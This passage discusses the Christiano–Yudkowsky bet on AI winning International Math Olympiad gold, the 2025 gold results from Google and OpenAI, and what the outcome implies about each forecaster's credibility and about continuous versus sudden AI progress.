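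The two sides of the bet had not agreed on exactly the same deadline. Comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* record that Christiano later proposed settling the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The difference in deadlines did not matter in the end. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes both companies' AIs winning gold in July 2025.

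Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's model also finished within the time limit. A year earlier, Willison notes, Google DeepMind had won silver with specialised systems that solved four of the six problems. People had to translate the problems for those systems first, and some solutions took up to three days.

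Yudkowsky won, and Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if he did. Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had (16% against 8%), so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%, at least on questions like this one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had put that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%, a ratio of only about 1.1.

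The result is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would then expect the danger sooner, but the medal would give him no direct reason to think alignment is harder.

It's also unclear whether AI reached gold in a jump. A theorem-proving system from OpenAI had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, so the later silver and gold results look like further steps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about the level of the 2025 result before it happened. Google had announced in May 2025 that a model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad, and the systems that won gold in July failed on the one "brutal" problem. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had expected AI to be likelier to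 solve the hardest problem than to win gold. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano on how soon AI would win gold, but the way it got there fits Christiano's picture of fast but continuous progress at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's view.
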